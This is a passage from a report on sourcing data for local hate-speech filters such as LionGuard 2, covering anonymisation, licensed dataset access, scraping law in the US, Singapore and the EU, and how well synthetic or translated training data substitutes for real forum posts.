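Paraphrasing is poorly suited to a safety dataset. In *Reddit Research Ethics*, Reagle (2023) summarizes his later work and recommends rearranging sentences and replacing uncommon words (for example, "toxic" with "radioactive"). In a local safety dataset, that would remove slang the filter needs, such as "ceca".

Redacting identifying passages looks more promising, because a developer could remove someone's employer and housing estate but keep the insult. Wen and Li trained a small model to find such passages, though nobody seems to have tried this on slang-heavy forum posts. Replacing the passages with false details protects people about as well on average, but the false details can point to an innocent person, and changing the facts could alter whether a post counts as harmful.

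Releasing only post identifiers respects authors' later deletions but provides no anonymity, because an identifier leads to the original post and its username. Publishing labels with the identifiers is worse, because together they amount to a list of accounts that somebody has judged hateful.

A developer can also release the trained filter and keep the posts private, but how safe this is depends on the filter. Language models can reproduce training text word for word, and Staab and colleagues cite evidence that this happens more in larger models and with text that appears repeatedly. TWGuard, which is a further-trained language model, could in principle do this. A small classifier like LionGuard 2's outputs only scores, so it can't write out a post, although an attacker might still be able to test whether a particular post was in its training data. Removing duplicates reduces the risk of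 memorisation, and before releasing a language model, a developer can test whether it completes training posts when given their opening words.

### ExtremeBB: sharing posts under licence

ExtremeBB is a collection of posts from extremist forums, including misogynistic and far-right ones. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a University of Cambridge research group, shares it only with academic researchers who sign a legal agreement meant to prevent misuse. ExtremeBB includes the addresses of images but not the images, to reduce the risk of storing illegal material.

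Restricting access to a dataset doesn't have to stop people from using it. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that ExtremeBB had grown to 71.5 million posts from 17 forums by 2025. Researchers had requested it 86 times and used it in twelve publications, including work on detecting hate speech. Across all its datasets, the centre had agreements with 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries.

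Applying to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre for data does slow researchers down. In a survey of its users, 23% were dissatisfied with how long the centre took to respond, and one PhD student had to send a reminder after her application seemed forgotten. Some of the delay comes from settling legal terms with applicants' universities. Another 32% had technical trouble setting up the data, which the centre has tried to fix with a web tool for searching it. Only 44 of the 452 people invited completed the survey, so these percentages are rough. The centre also has to pay for this work, and its *A decade of data sharing* (2025) mentions that it is looking for long-term funding for its infrastructure.

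A licence makes researchers accountable but doesn't hide the authors' identities from them. In some studies, researchers have used the centre's forum data to try to link accounts run by the same person, which makes sense for research on crime but would be alarming for a dataset of ordinary Singaporeans' comments. A licence for such a dataset should therefore explicitly forbid re-identification, except in approved tests of the dataset's own protections. None of the review's four research questions concerns misuse, so the review offers little evidence of how well licences deter it.

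An academic licence also wouldn't help a company or a government agency such as GovTech that wants to build a filter. The host could instead train the filter on its own computers and hand over only the finished filter. The developer wouldn't need a copy of the posts, but would have to trust the host's labels or pay for an independent check.

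## What do terms of service and the law allow?

A developer who wants its own copy of a forum's posts faces at least four separate legal questions. Contract law covers promises to the forum, such as its terms of service. Copyright covers copying the posts, which usually belong to the people who wrote them. Anti-circumvention rules cover getting past technical barriers, such as CAPTCHAs. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, no matter who owns the text.

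Permission under one of a forum's terms of service, computer access law, copyright law or data protection law doesn't give permission under the others. If a forum's owner agrees in writing to let a developer crawl the site, the developer isn't breaking the terms or evading a barrier by doing so. But the owner may have no right to license its users' posts, and a user in France keeps her data protection rights whatever the owner signs.

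### What Reddit allows

Reddit's user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping without permission. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Anthropic's lawyer accepted this reading at a hearing in March 2026. A search engine can therefore index Reddit's pages if Reddit allows its crawler, but a company that copies the posts to train a model needs an agreement.

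Reddit started selling licenses to its data soon after it began charging for its API in 2023. It has licensed data for AI training to Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. In 2024 it published a policy that requires commercial users to have a contract but lets academics and other non-commercial users ask for free access. That summer it changed its robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers may visit, to disallow most crawlers.

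Researchers approved to use Reddit data don't automatically get permission to train a filter on it. Reddit's June 2023 API terms give no right to train a machine learning model on users' posts without permission from the posts' owners, who are normally the users. A university with access to r/Singapore comments for studying hate speech could therefore break the terms by training a filter on them. A government agency such as GovTech is neither an academic group nor an ordinary customer, so it would probably have to ask Reddit which rules apply.

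### Do the terms bind someone who never agreed to them?

Someone who opens an account usually has to accept the terms, so a contract is easy to prove. A contract with a logged-out visitor is harder to prove. American courts generally ask whether the visitor had fair notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement, and a link at the bottom of a page may not be enough. The wording of the terms also matters. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out.

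This defence is becoming less useful on Reddit. In 2026 Reddit ended logged-out access to the machine-readable versions of its pages, so anyone who uses them now needs an account, which requires accepting the user agreement.

Someone who downloads old posts from an archive such as Arctic Shift may have no contract with Reddit. But the archive can't grant rights it doesn't have, so the downloader still needs a legal basis for using the posts under copyright and data protection law.

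### Reddit v. Anthropic: a ruling about which court

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped the site to train its chatbot, Claude. Reddit sued under state law for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on Reddit's servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims.

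The US Copyright Act overrides a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the plaintiff asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to make copies. If the claim has an "extra element" that changes its nature, the rights are not equivalent and the claim survives.

Judge Trina Thompson decided that Reddit's posts probably met the first condition but that none of the five claims met the second. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains her reasons. For instance, the user agreement imposes duties that copyright law doesn't, and the interference claim concerns privacy rights that Reddit's contract gives its users. Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026.

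Thompson found in her order that Reddit and Anthropic "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", according to Rijo's article on the marketing news site PPC Land. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports the same finding.

But the headline, though it quotes Thompson accurately, is misleading about where the case stands. She was deciding only which court should hear it. Her statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer, as Rijo explains further down. Anthropic's lawyer told her that Reddit had offered "an allegation of a bargain". The state court still has to decide whether there was a contract, whether Anthropic broke it and what Reddit lost.

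The order could still matter a lot to AI developers, because fair use is a defence only to copyright claims, and a company that wins on fair use might still lose a claim under a forum's terms. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence for training language models on books, though one of them refused to extend it to keeping a library of pirated copies.

Other courts may not follow Thompson. Federal judges must send a case back if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction, which made Reddit's task easier. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the federal appeals court above her ruled in 2024 that copyright law displaced website owners' claims against Google over how it displayed their pages. Those claims involved unjust enrichment and a contract implied by law, not one that anybody had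 accepted. But the federal appeals court in New York had gone further in 2022, throwing out a breach of contract claim by the lyrics site Genius on the same ground. Whether a forum can enforce its terms against a scraper may depend on where it sues.

### Robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and search results

A developer can also scrape a forum without visiting it, by copying the excerpts in search results. Reddit and Google have sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for this, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 of that law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Someone can be liable for the bypassing even if copying the work would have been lawful, though American appeals courts disagree about how closely the bypassing must relate to infringement.

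A robots.txt file doesn't seem to count as such a measure. In December 2025, New York judge Sidney Stein ruled against the publisher Ziff Davis on this point in its case against OpenAI. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls it the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. The file is only a request to stay away, and nothing happens to a crawler that ignores it. SerpApi's *Reddit promised its users an open internet then it closed the door* similarly says that Reddit is relying on crawlers' good faith.

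When a search request comes from a source Google doesn't recognise, its SearchGuard system sends back a small piece of code. An ordinary browser runs the code and returns information about itself without the user noticing. Software that sends huge numbers of queries usually can't do this, so Google doesn't show it the results.

Two federal judges considered SearchGuard in July 2026 and reached different results. In Google's case against SerpApi, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims on 20 July. Google had not claimed copyright in its results pages, and many of them contain no copyrighted material. She permanently dismissed the claims over those pages, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google’s DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026). Other pages contain protected material, such as licensed pictures, but Google had alleged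 nothing to suggest that the copyright owners had authorized it to use SearchGuard. She let Google try again with the claims over those pages.

About ten days later, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case proceed against SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect excerpts from Reddit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he distinguished the case from Google's because Reddit had pointed to the rights users grant it in the user agreement, and to terms in its deal with Google that restrict use of the posts and require protection against unauthorised access. He found this enough to suggest that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, if only in a broad sense.

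SerpApi and Perplexity also argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor can read. Engelmayer disagreed, and compared SearchGuard to a front door with face recognition that opens only for residents.

Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt and has long criticised such suits, objects that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit, and that no defendant was a party to Reddit's deal with Google. The first objection has some merit, since few Reddit users can have thought they were authorising Google's bot detector. But Engelmayer read the DMCA as allowing anyone injured by circumvention to sue, whether or not they own the copyright. He also noted that Reddit itself wrote tens of thousands of posts and comments on the site.

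All of these rulings came early in their cases, and nobody has yet proved what SerpApi or Perplexity did. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would be a violation.

| Case | Ruling | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, December 2025 | Ignoring robots.txt does not violate the anti-circumvention rules | Copyright and other claims |
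| Reddit v. Anthropic, March 2026 | The case belongs in a California state court | Whether Anthropic broke a contract or any other state law |
| Google v. SerpApi, July and November 2026 | Google's complaints were inadequate | Whether SerpApi's scraping is lawful |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, July 2026 | Reddit's main DMCA claims can proceed | Whether SerpApi and Perplexity circumvented SearchGuard |

Google amended its complaint and lost again in November. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge gave Google until 30 November to file a better complaint, or the case would end for good. He stresses that she did not declare the scraping lawful.

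Someone who hires a scraping service to build a safety dataset may still be responsible for the scraping, because Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity itself circumvented SearchGuard by setting the parameters and running the queries. Short excerpts can also be protected. Copyright doesn't cover a name or slogan of a few words, so it doesn't protect "ceca", but a comment of several sentences may well qualify. Engelmayer also accepted that scraping could damage Reddit's reputation by undermining its delete button, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and trauma.

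Engelmayer also dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because copyright law overrides them. Four months earlier, Thompson had let claims with the same names proceed.

US law may also apply to foreign companies. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Engelmayer later refused to dismiss one of the DMCA claims against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company, because Reddit had alleged enough activity inside the United States. The ruling is probably relevant to a Singaporean developer who runs a crawler on American servers.

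### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

For the HardwareZone half of LionGuard's data, Foo and Khoo relied on Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, which lets people copy works for "computational data analysis" without asking the owner. Section 243 defines this to include using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of information. The Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images, and training a classifier to recognise Singlish insults fits the definition easily.

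Section 244 sets the conditions. The developer must:

- make the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare for it, and use it for nothing else
- have lawful access to the material it copies
- not supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify the results or for joint research related to the analysis
- not knowingly copy from an infringing source, with a narrow exception for purposes that the government prescribes.

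The exception covers companies as well as universities, and copyright owners can't opt out, which makes it one of the most permissive in the world for training. It is much more restrictive about publishing. A developer can send labelled comments to a university that is checking the labels, but can't rely on the exception to put the same file on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

Lawful access is the condition most likely to cause trouble. The Act gives two illustrations of people who lack it: one who gets round a paywall and one who breaks a database's terms of use. A ban on scraping in a forum's terms should not by itself defeat the exception, because section 187 makes a contract term void to the extent that it excludes or restricts this permitted use, directly or indirectly, and the second illustration does not count breaches of void terms.

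A term that bans analysing posts with a computer is therefore void. A rule against sharing passwords is presumably valid, because it restricts who can log in and has little to do with analysis. The validity of a general ban on bots is less clear. The forum could argue that the ban only protects its servers, while the developer could reply that nobody can analyse millions of comments by hand. The developer seems to have the better argument if it crawls slowly, but no Singaporean court seems to have settled the point.

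Section 187 may also be of little help against a foreign platform. Californian law governs Reddit's user agreement, and a Californian court might enforce a term that would be void under Singapore law.

Downloading Reddit comments from an archive, as GovTech did, raises a separate legal question. If Pushshift had no right to copy the comments, its files could be infringing copies, and what the downloader knew would then matter under section 244. In 2023 Reddit publicly accused Pushshift of breaking its API terms. Breaking an API contract isn't the same as infringing copyright, but a developer who downloads such files today would find it hard to claim ignorance of the problem.

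### Europe's two exceptions

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions that mine texts for scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone else, for any purpose, but a copyright owner can opt out.

| | Singapore, section 244 | EU, Article 3 | EU, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Research organisations and cultural institutions | Anyone |
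| Commercial use | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Lawful access required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | No | Yes |
| Can a contract override it? | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping copies | Permitted for the analysis | Permitted for research, with suitable security | Only as long as the mining requires |

In 2024, a Hamburg court applied the research exception to the German non-profit LAION, which had copied a photographer's picture while assembling a dataset of images and captions that others used to train AI systems. The court held that creating the dataset counted as scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. A university that builds a hate speech dataset could make a similar argument, but a company selling a guardrail would normally have to rely on Article 4.

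The directive mentions machine-readable opt-outs as the appropriate form for online material, but it is unclear whose opt-out counts on a forum. Article 4 gives the right to the copyright owner, who is usually the person who wrote the post, while the forum controls the robots.txt file. A forum with only a non-exclusive licence might not be entitled to opt out for its users, and they have no practical way to do it themselves. A cautious company would respect the forum's signal even if it has no legal effect, because the terms of service can still forbid mining that Article 4 would otherwise allow.

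The United States has no text-mining exception of this kind. Developers there rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case after the copying has happened.

### Legitimate interests and sensitive data under the GDPR

None of these copyright exceptions deals with the people in the posts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to someone who can reasonably be identified. The re-identification experiments show that deleting usernames often doesn't make people anonymous, so a forum dataset will usually be personal data. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

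Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Since developers rarely have consent, a company would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which involves three steps:

1. Identify a lawful and specific interest, such as blocking racial abuse in a chatbot.
2. Show that the data is necessary, meaning that less intrusive data wouldn't do the job.
3. Weigh the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people in the data.

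The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the legitimate interest test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that developing a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour could be a legitimate interest, and developing a hate speech filter seems similar. For scraped data, the board suggested safeguards such as excluding sensitive sources, respecting sites that object to scraping, and letting people opt out before training.

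The second step may be the hardest for a huge scrape. Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese classifier did well with only about a thousand texts, so a developer who wants to keep nine million comments needs to explain why a few thousand wouldn't be enough. Finding rare harms is a decent reason to collect many comments, but a weaker reason to keep them all after picking out the useful ones.

Public authorities can't use legitimate interests as the legal basis for their official tasks. A European counterpart of GovTech would have to rely on its public duties instead, so it would need a law that gives it those duties.

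Sensitive data needs a second justification. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexuality, unless a listed exception applies. Hate speech datasets contain a lot of this data. The nurse who describes a slur against Filipinos reveals her ethnic origin, and someone who rants about immigration reveals his politics. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

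One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. It might cover the nurse, if she chose to write on a board anyone can read. It wouldn't cover a commenter's claim that a named politician is gay, because the politician didn't publish it.

Another exception covers scientific research. It requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and a basis in EU or national law, so its scope varies between countries. In the GDPR's preamble, "research" has a broad meaning that includes privately funded work, but a company would still struggle to justify calling ordinary product development research.

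### Notices, and a proposal to loosen the rules

The GDPR also requires an organisation that collects personal data indirectly to tell the people concerned within a month. A developer could not realistically do this for 100,000 pseudonymous accounts. Article 14 waives individual notices where they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly for research, but the organisation must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. A developer could post a notice on the forum with an address for objections, as Lobban and colleagues did.

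In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developing AI systems can be a legitimate interest, subject to the usual balancing against individuals' interests and rights. The draft would also add an exception for leftover sensitive data in AI training sets, provided developers try to avoid collecting such data and remove what they find.

That exception suits a chatbot company that scrapes the web and picks up some medical details by accident. It suits a hate speech dataset poorly, because the developer deliberately collects threads about ethnicity and religion, and removing them would ruin the dataset. Developers would need to check the final text EU lawmakers adopt before relying on the exception.

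### Publicly available data in Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act is much simpler for a scraper. Organisations generally need consent to collect personal data, but not if the data is generally available to the public. A comment on an open HardwareZone board would normally qualify. The Act has no equivalent to Article 9 of the GDPR, which sets separate rules for sensitive data, though the regulator expects more care with information such as medical records.

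Singaporean and European law also treat deletion differently, though the moral case for honouring it is the same in both places. Guidance from Singapore's regulator allows an organisation to keep using data that was public when collected, even if it no longer is. Someone who deletes a HardwareZone comment therefore can't use Singapore's Act to have it removed from a dataset, whereas a European could object or ask for erasure, subject to exceptions for research.

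In Singapore, the organisation must still use the data for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, keep it secure, and stop keeping it in identifiable form when it no longer has a legal or business need to. None of these rules applied to LionGuard, because the Act exempts government agencies such as GovTech, which follow separate public-sector rules.

### What the Digital Services Act opens to researchers

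European law also gives researchers a right to some platform data. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 creates two routes:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers at research organisations, after vetting by a national regulator |
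| What they get | Posts and other material visible on the platform, in real time where possible | Data that the regulator requests from the platform on their behalf |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying systemic risks in the EU, or how well platforms reduce them |

Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, when detailed rules came into force. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

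The non-public route is attractive for safety research because it could in principle provide records of removed posts, which scrapers cannot collect after removal. A team could use these records to measure how much hate in Polish or Maltese is removed before anyone outside the platform sees it.

Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act is of little use for building local filters. Illegal hate speech counts as a systemic risk, but researchers can use the data only to study such risks, and training a commercial guardrail would be hard to justify as that kind of study. The law covers only risks in the EU, so a study of Singlish slurs wouldn't qualify. The rules also don't apply to small boards, and they didn't apply to Reddit in 2024.

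### One forum project, four answers

Suppose a small Singaporean company wants 200,000 posts from Kopi Corner, an imaginary local forum that anyone can read. The forum's terms ban automated copying, and its robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers. A CAPTCHA appears when a visitor opens more than 500 pages in an hour. The company plans to train a classifier and then publish the labelled posts.

The ban on copying in the forum's terms of service is probably void in Singapore as far as it prevents computational data analysis. A rule that protects the forum's servers might still be enforceable, so the company should crawl slowly. At 20 posts per page, it needs 10,000 pages, which would take about 28 hours at one page every ten seconds.

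**Copyright.** Section 244 covers copying the posts and training the classifier, provided the company's access is lawful. It doesn't cover publishing the posts. The company could publish the classifier and share the posts with a university that is verifying the results.

**Technical barriers.** At one page every ten seconds, the company requests 360 pages an hour, which is too few to trigger the CAPTCHA. Staying below the limit doesn't circumvent it. If the company sent its requests through 50 proxy addresses to work faster while looking like 50 visitors, it would be doing roughly what Reddit accuses SerpApi of doing. Singapore also has its own laws against circumvention and unauthorised access to computers.

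**Data protection.** The posts are publicly available, so the company doesn't need consent, but it must keep them secure and use them for an appropriate purpose. The GDPR probably wouldn't apply just because a few members live in Berlin, since the company isn't offering them anything or monitoring them. It could apply if the company built profiles of individual authors.

An Irish company with the same plan for an Irish forum would face tighter legal limits. The forum could enforce its ban on copying, at least if the company had accepted the terms, and the robots.txt file might count as an opt-out under Article 4. Even a slow crawl that never triggered the CAPTCHA could therefore be unlawful. The company would also need to pass the legitimate interests test, find an exception for the sensitive data and publish a notice.

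The Irish company's best option is probably to ask the forum for a licence. This would resolve the contract and CAPTCHA problems. It would cover copyright only if members had given the forum the right to license their posts to others, so the company should read the forum's terms for members before paying. The company would still have to do all of the data protection work itself.

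## Can synthetic data replace scraped posts?

A developer who can't get a licence for a forum's posts could instead train on synthetic data, which is text that a language model writes, rewrites or translates. So far it looks like a poor replacement for real local posts, but it can fill particular gaps in a dataset and is very useful for building tests.

There are four main methods, and each needs local knowledge at a different point:

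| Method | Starting material | What happens to it | Local knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Labelled texts in another language | A model translates them, usually keeping the labels | Equivalent insults, and how offensive each one is |
| Rewriting | Real local posts | A model changes the wording or form but keeps the meaning | Enough to notice when a rewrite has lost the slang or the harm |
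| Generation from descriptions | Topics, customs and imaginary speakers | A model writes new texts, and models or people label them | Norms, taboos and current slang, most of which the model must already know |
| Templates | Sentences with gaps for a group or slur | Software fills the gaps | Which groups people attack, and how speakers would phrase it |

### Two translation trials with the same model

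English has far more labelled data than most languages, so translating it is an attractive option. The targets often have to change too, since people in different countries attack different groups. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) therefore describes ways to translate a handful of English examples into Hindi and Vietnamese while replacing the targets.

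Tan and colleagues tried to add Malay and Tamil to LionGuard 2's training data by having GPT-4o mini translate their Singlish comments. They then tested the resulting filters on Tamil:

| Training texts | F1 on RabakBench | F1 on SGHateCheck | F1 on SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and English (the final version) | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.715 |
| Singlish only | 0.509 | 0.456 | 0.300 |
| Singlish plus Malay and Tamil translations | 0.231 | 0.365 | 0.231 |
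| Tamil translations only | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.092 |

In the fairest comparison, between the second and third rows, adding translations more than halved the F1 score on RabakBench. Tan and colleagues dropped the translations in both languages. After reading some, they suspected GPT-4o mini had either toned down the abuse or misunderstood it. If a toned-down translation keeps its "unsafe" label, the filter learns to flag mild remarks as harmful.

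For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues translated with the same model, GPT-4o mini, but gave it much more help. They held workshops with professional translators based in Singapore, who worked in three rounds. The translators first chose the best of three machine translations or wrote their own. They then compared the human versions with the best machine ones, shortlisted up to two, and picked one in the last round. The workshops produced 20 reference translations for each language. For each new text, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini between 10 and 20 of these as examples, with the most relevant first.

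A second group of speakers then rated a sample of the results from 1 to 5. The Chinese and Malay translations scored within 0.2 points of those that people had checked. Chua and colleagues also compared the numerical representations of each text and its translation. This measure is nearly useless for Tamil, because even the translators' versions scored only 0.31, compared with 0.73 for Malay.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers judged how well the translations read, while Tan and colleagues measured what a classifier learned from them. The obvious next test would be to train LionGuard 2 on translations made with the workshop examples, which nobody seems to have done.

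Bad translation may also be only part of the reason for the low Tamil scores. GPT-4o mini translated RabakBench's Tamil test texts too, yet a filter trained only on GPT-4o mini's Tamil translations scored just 0.212 on them. All the embedding models Tan and colleagues tried did poorly on Tamil, so the classifier may have had little to learn from, whichever translation it was trained on.

### SEA-Guard: generating text from descriptions of local culture

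Translating an English dataset can't add topics that the dataset never covered. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) instead generated training data from descriptions of Southeast Asian culture. The resulting family of guardrails covers eight languages, including Burmese, Malay, Tamil and Thai.

The process starts with a specification that combines a country, one of 53 cultural topics, a type of prompt and the desired safety label. One model turns this into detailed guidelines, much like those a human annotator would get. Another model writes the prompt from these guidelines, a target language and a persona (an imaginary person of a given country, age and sex). The country matters because neighbouring countries can have different rules for the same festival. During Songkran, the new year festival, a ritual bathing takes place at the beginning in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

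A model then labeled each text ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Four scores of 0.5, four of 0.75 and two of 1, for example, would average 0.7, above the cut-off of 0.66 for "harmful". Tasawong and colleagues discarded texts whose label or country didn't match the specification. They also removed texts that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence, because those would teach a guardrail to rely on keywords. About 870,000 texts per language remained.

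The project's 32 native speakers each reviewed 100 texts. They found about 80% good and another 12% awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8%, mostly in Burmese, were both poorly written and poorly labelled.

These are average precision scores on SEA-SafeguardBench, a test of Southeast Asian safety issues:

| Guardrail | All cultural prompts | Harder prompts in Southeast Asian languages | Chatbot replies |
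|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 8B | 0.795 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.780 | 0.594 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.746 | 0.476 | 0.728 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 0.721 | 0.410 | 0.647 |
| LionGuard 2 | 0.657 | 0.419 | 0.440 |

SEA-Guard clearly beat PolyGuard, which was trained on translated English data. But ShieldGemma, a larger model trained mainly on English, did about as well as SEA-Guard on the harder prompts, so generated cultural data isn't the only way to get a good score. SEA-Guard also started from a model already adapted to the region, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead over PolyGuard came from the generated data. Tasawong led the work on both SEA-Guard and the benchmark. LionGuard 2's low score mostly shows that training a filter on real posts from Singapore doesn't prepare it for Thailand or Myanmar.

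CultureGuard, a 2025 project by Joshi and colleagues at Nvidia, is a compromise between the two methods. It translates English safety data and adapts it to other cultures. According to Chu and colleagues, Joshi's team acknowledges that fully synthetic data may miss linguistic nuances and new kinds of harm rooted in a particular culture. Nvidia's guardrail had more Mandarin training data than TWGuard but scored a lower F1 on the Taiwanese test. However, TWGuard had an advantage because its training and test texts came from the same pool.

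### Do the gains carry over to human-written posts?

A filter trained on machine-written text may do well on machine-written tests simply because the two are alike. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on this, with about 791,000 generated English texts on 34 groups. GPT-4o read hateful posts from 4chan and described the kind of person likely to have written each one. The researchers added more ordinary personas from an existing collection, and eight language models wrote short remarks in the voices of 2,285 selected personas. Six automated judges labelled the remarks, and a balanced selection of 67,452 became the training set.

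A small language model trained only on this set scored an F1 of 0.889 on HateBenchSet, which is also machine-written, but averaged 0.737 on three sets of human-written posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a filter trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets, scored lower on HateBenchSet (0.827) but higher on the human-written posts (0.771). A developer who looked only at the synthetic test would pick the filter that did worse on human-written posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa's lead on those posts may be inflated, though, because its 13 training datasets could overlap with the tests.

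Zhang and colleagues also gave existing models further training on the synthetic set. Separating their results by type of test gives these changes in F1:

| Model | Change on the machine-written test | Average change on three human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +0.114 | +0.020 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +0.090 | +0.007 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +0.084 | 0.000 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +0.044 | −0.008 |
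| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.075 | +0.077 |

The first four models were already hate speech filters, and they gained little or nothing on human-written posts. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, gained as much on human-written posts as on machine-written ones. So synthetic data can teach a model a lot about hate speech, but much of this seems to be what a filter would learn from existing datasets anyway.

The human-written tests are also easier to classify than real forum posts. Zhang and colleagues removed posts labelled merely "offensive", which are often the hardest, and hate is far more common in these tests than in a random sample of posts. They also say synthetic data shouldn't replace human-written benchmarks.

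Variety in the generated text helps. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised the average F1 by about 0.04, and scores rose on all three human-written tests. Personas also made a single model's outputs more varied. Still, people who read a sample of the finished texts judged only 59% of them to be human-written.

It is harder to confirm that synthetic data covers target groups better. The training set has nearly equal numbers of texts for each group, whereas the largest group in HateXplain has 894 times as many as the smallest. For each of 12 groups that a small model had struggled with, training on all 34 groups worked better than training on that group alone. However, the full set was more than 30 times larger, and the test was machine-written. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*,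 found that results can differ greatly between target groups and that simpler ways of expanding a dataset sometimes helped more than text from advanced language models.

Rewriting real posts may preserve more of how people write. In *Don’t Augment, Rewrite?* (Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli, 2024), training on rewritten posts seemed to make classifiers more robust when tested on other datasets.

TWGuard tested synthetic data on a small scale for a local language variety. Chu and colleagues had few unsafe prompts from real chatbot users, so they had a language model write unsafe variants of harmless ones. People checked every variant and kept 633, which make up almost half of TWGuard's unsafe examples. The team then trained one version of the filter with these variants and one without, each on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts.

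On the 665 test texts, adding the variants reduced false alarms from about nine to five but increased missed harms from about three to five. The net improvement of two texts could easily be chance, and the version with the variants also had twice as much training data.

None of these studies compares equal amounts of real and generated Singlish. LionGuard 2 did better with authentic local comments than with English data, but that doesn't show how well it would have done with generated Singlish.

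### What template tests diagnose

A template suite is the most controlled kind of synthetic data. SGHateCheck has 28 types of test for Singlish, each checking one ability, such as recognising a threat, a misspelled slur or a negated insult. Ng and colleagues report that translators wrote about a quarter of the Singlish templates and almost a third of the Malay ones by hand. One original English template contains the phrase "fuck off forever", which has no direct Malay equivalent, so the translators used an expression meaning "die forever".

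The results can show a developer what to fix. For example, Ng and colleagues trained the language model Mistral on existing hate speech datasets. It then caught 80% of the hateful Singlish sentences, but cleared only 44% of the harmless sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. A filter with this weakness would block someone who quotes a slur to complain about it. An overall F1 score would not have revealed the weakness, which a developer can fix by adding more examples of people condemning hate.

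A filter's average score on the suite doesn't estimate how well it will perform on a forum, because the suite's designers decide how many sentences of each type to include. Suppose a filter catches 90% of plainly worded hate and 20% of coded hate. It will catch 83% of the hateful sentences in a suite where 90% of them are plainly worded, but 55% on a forum where half of the hate is coded.

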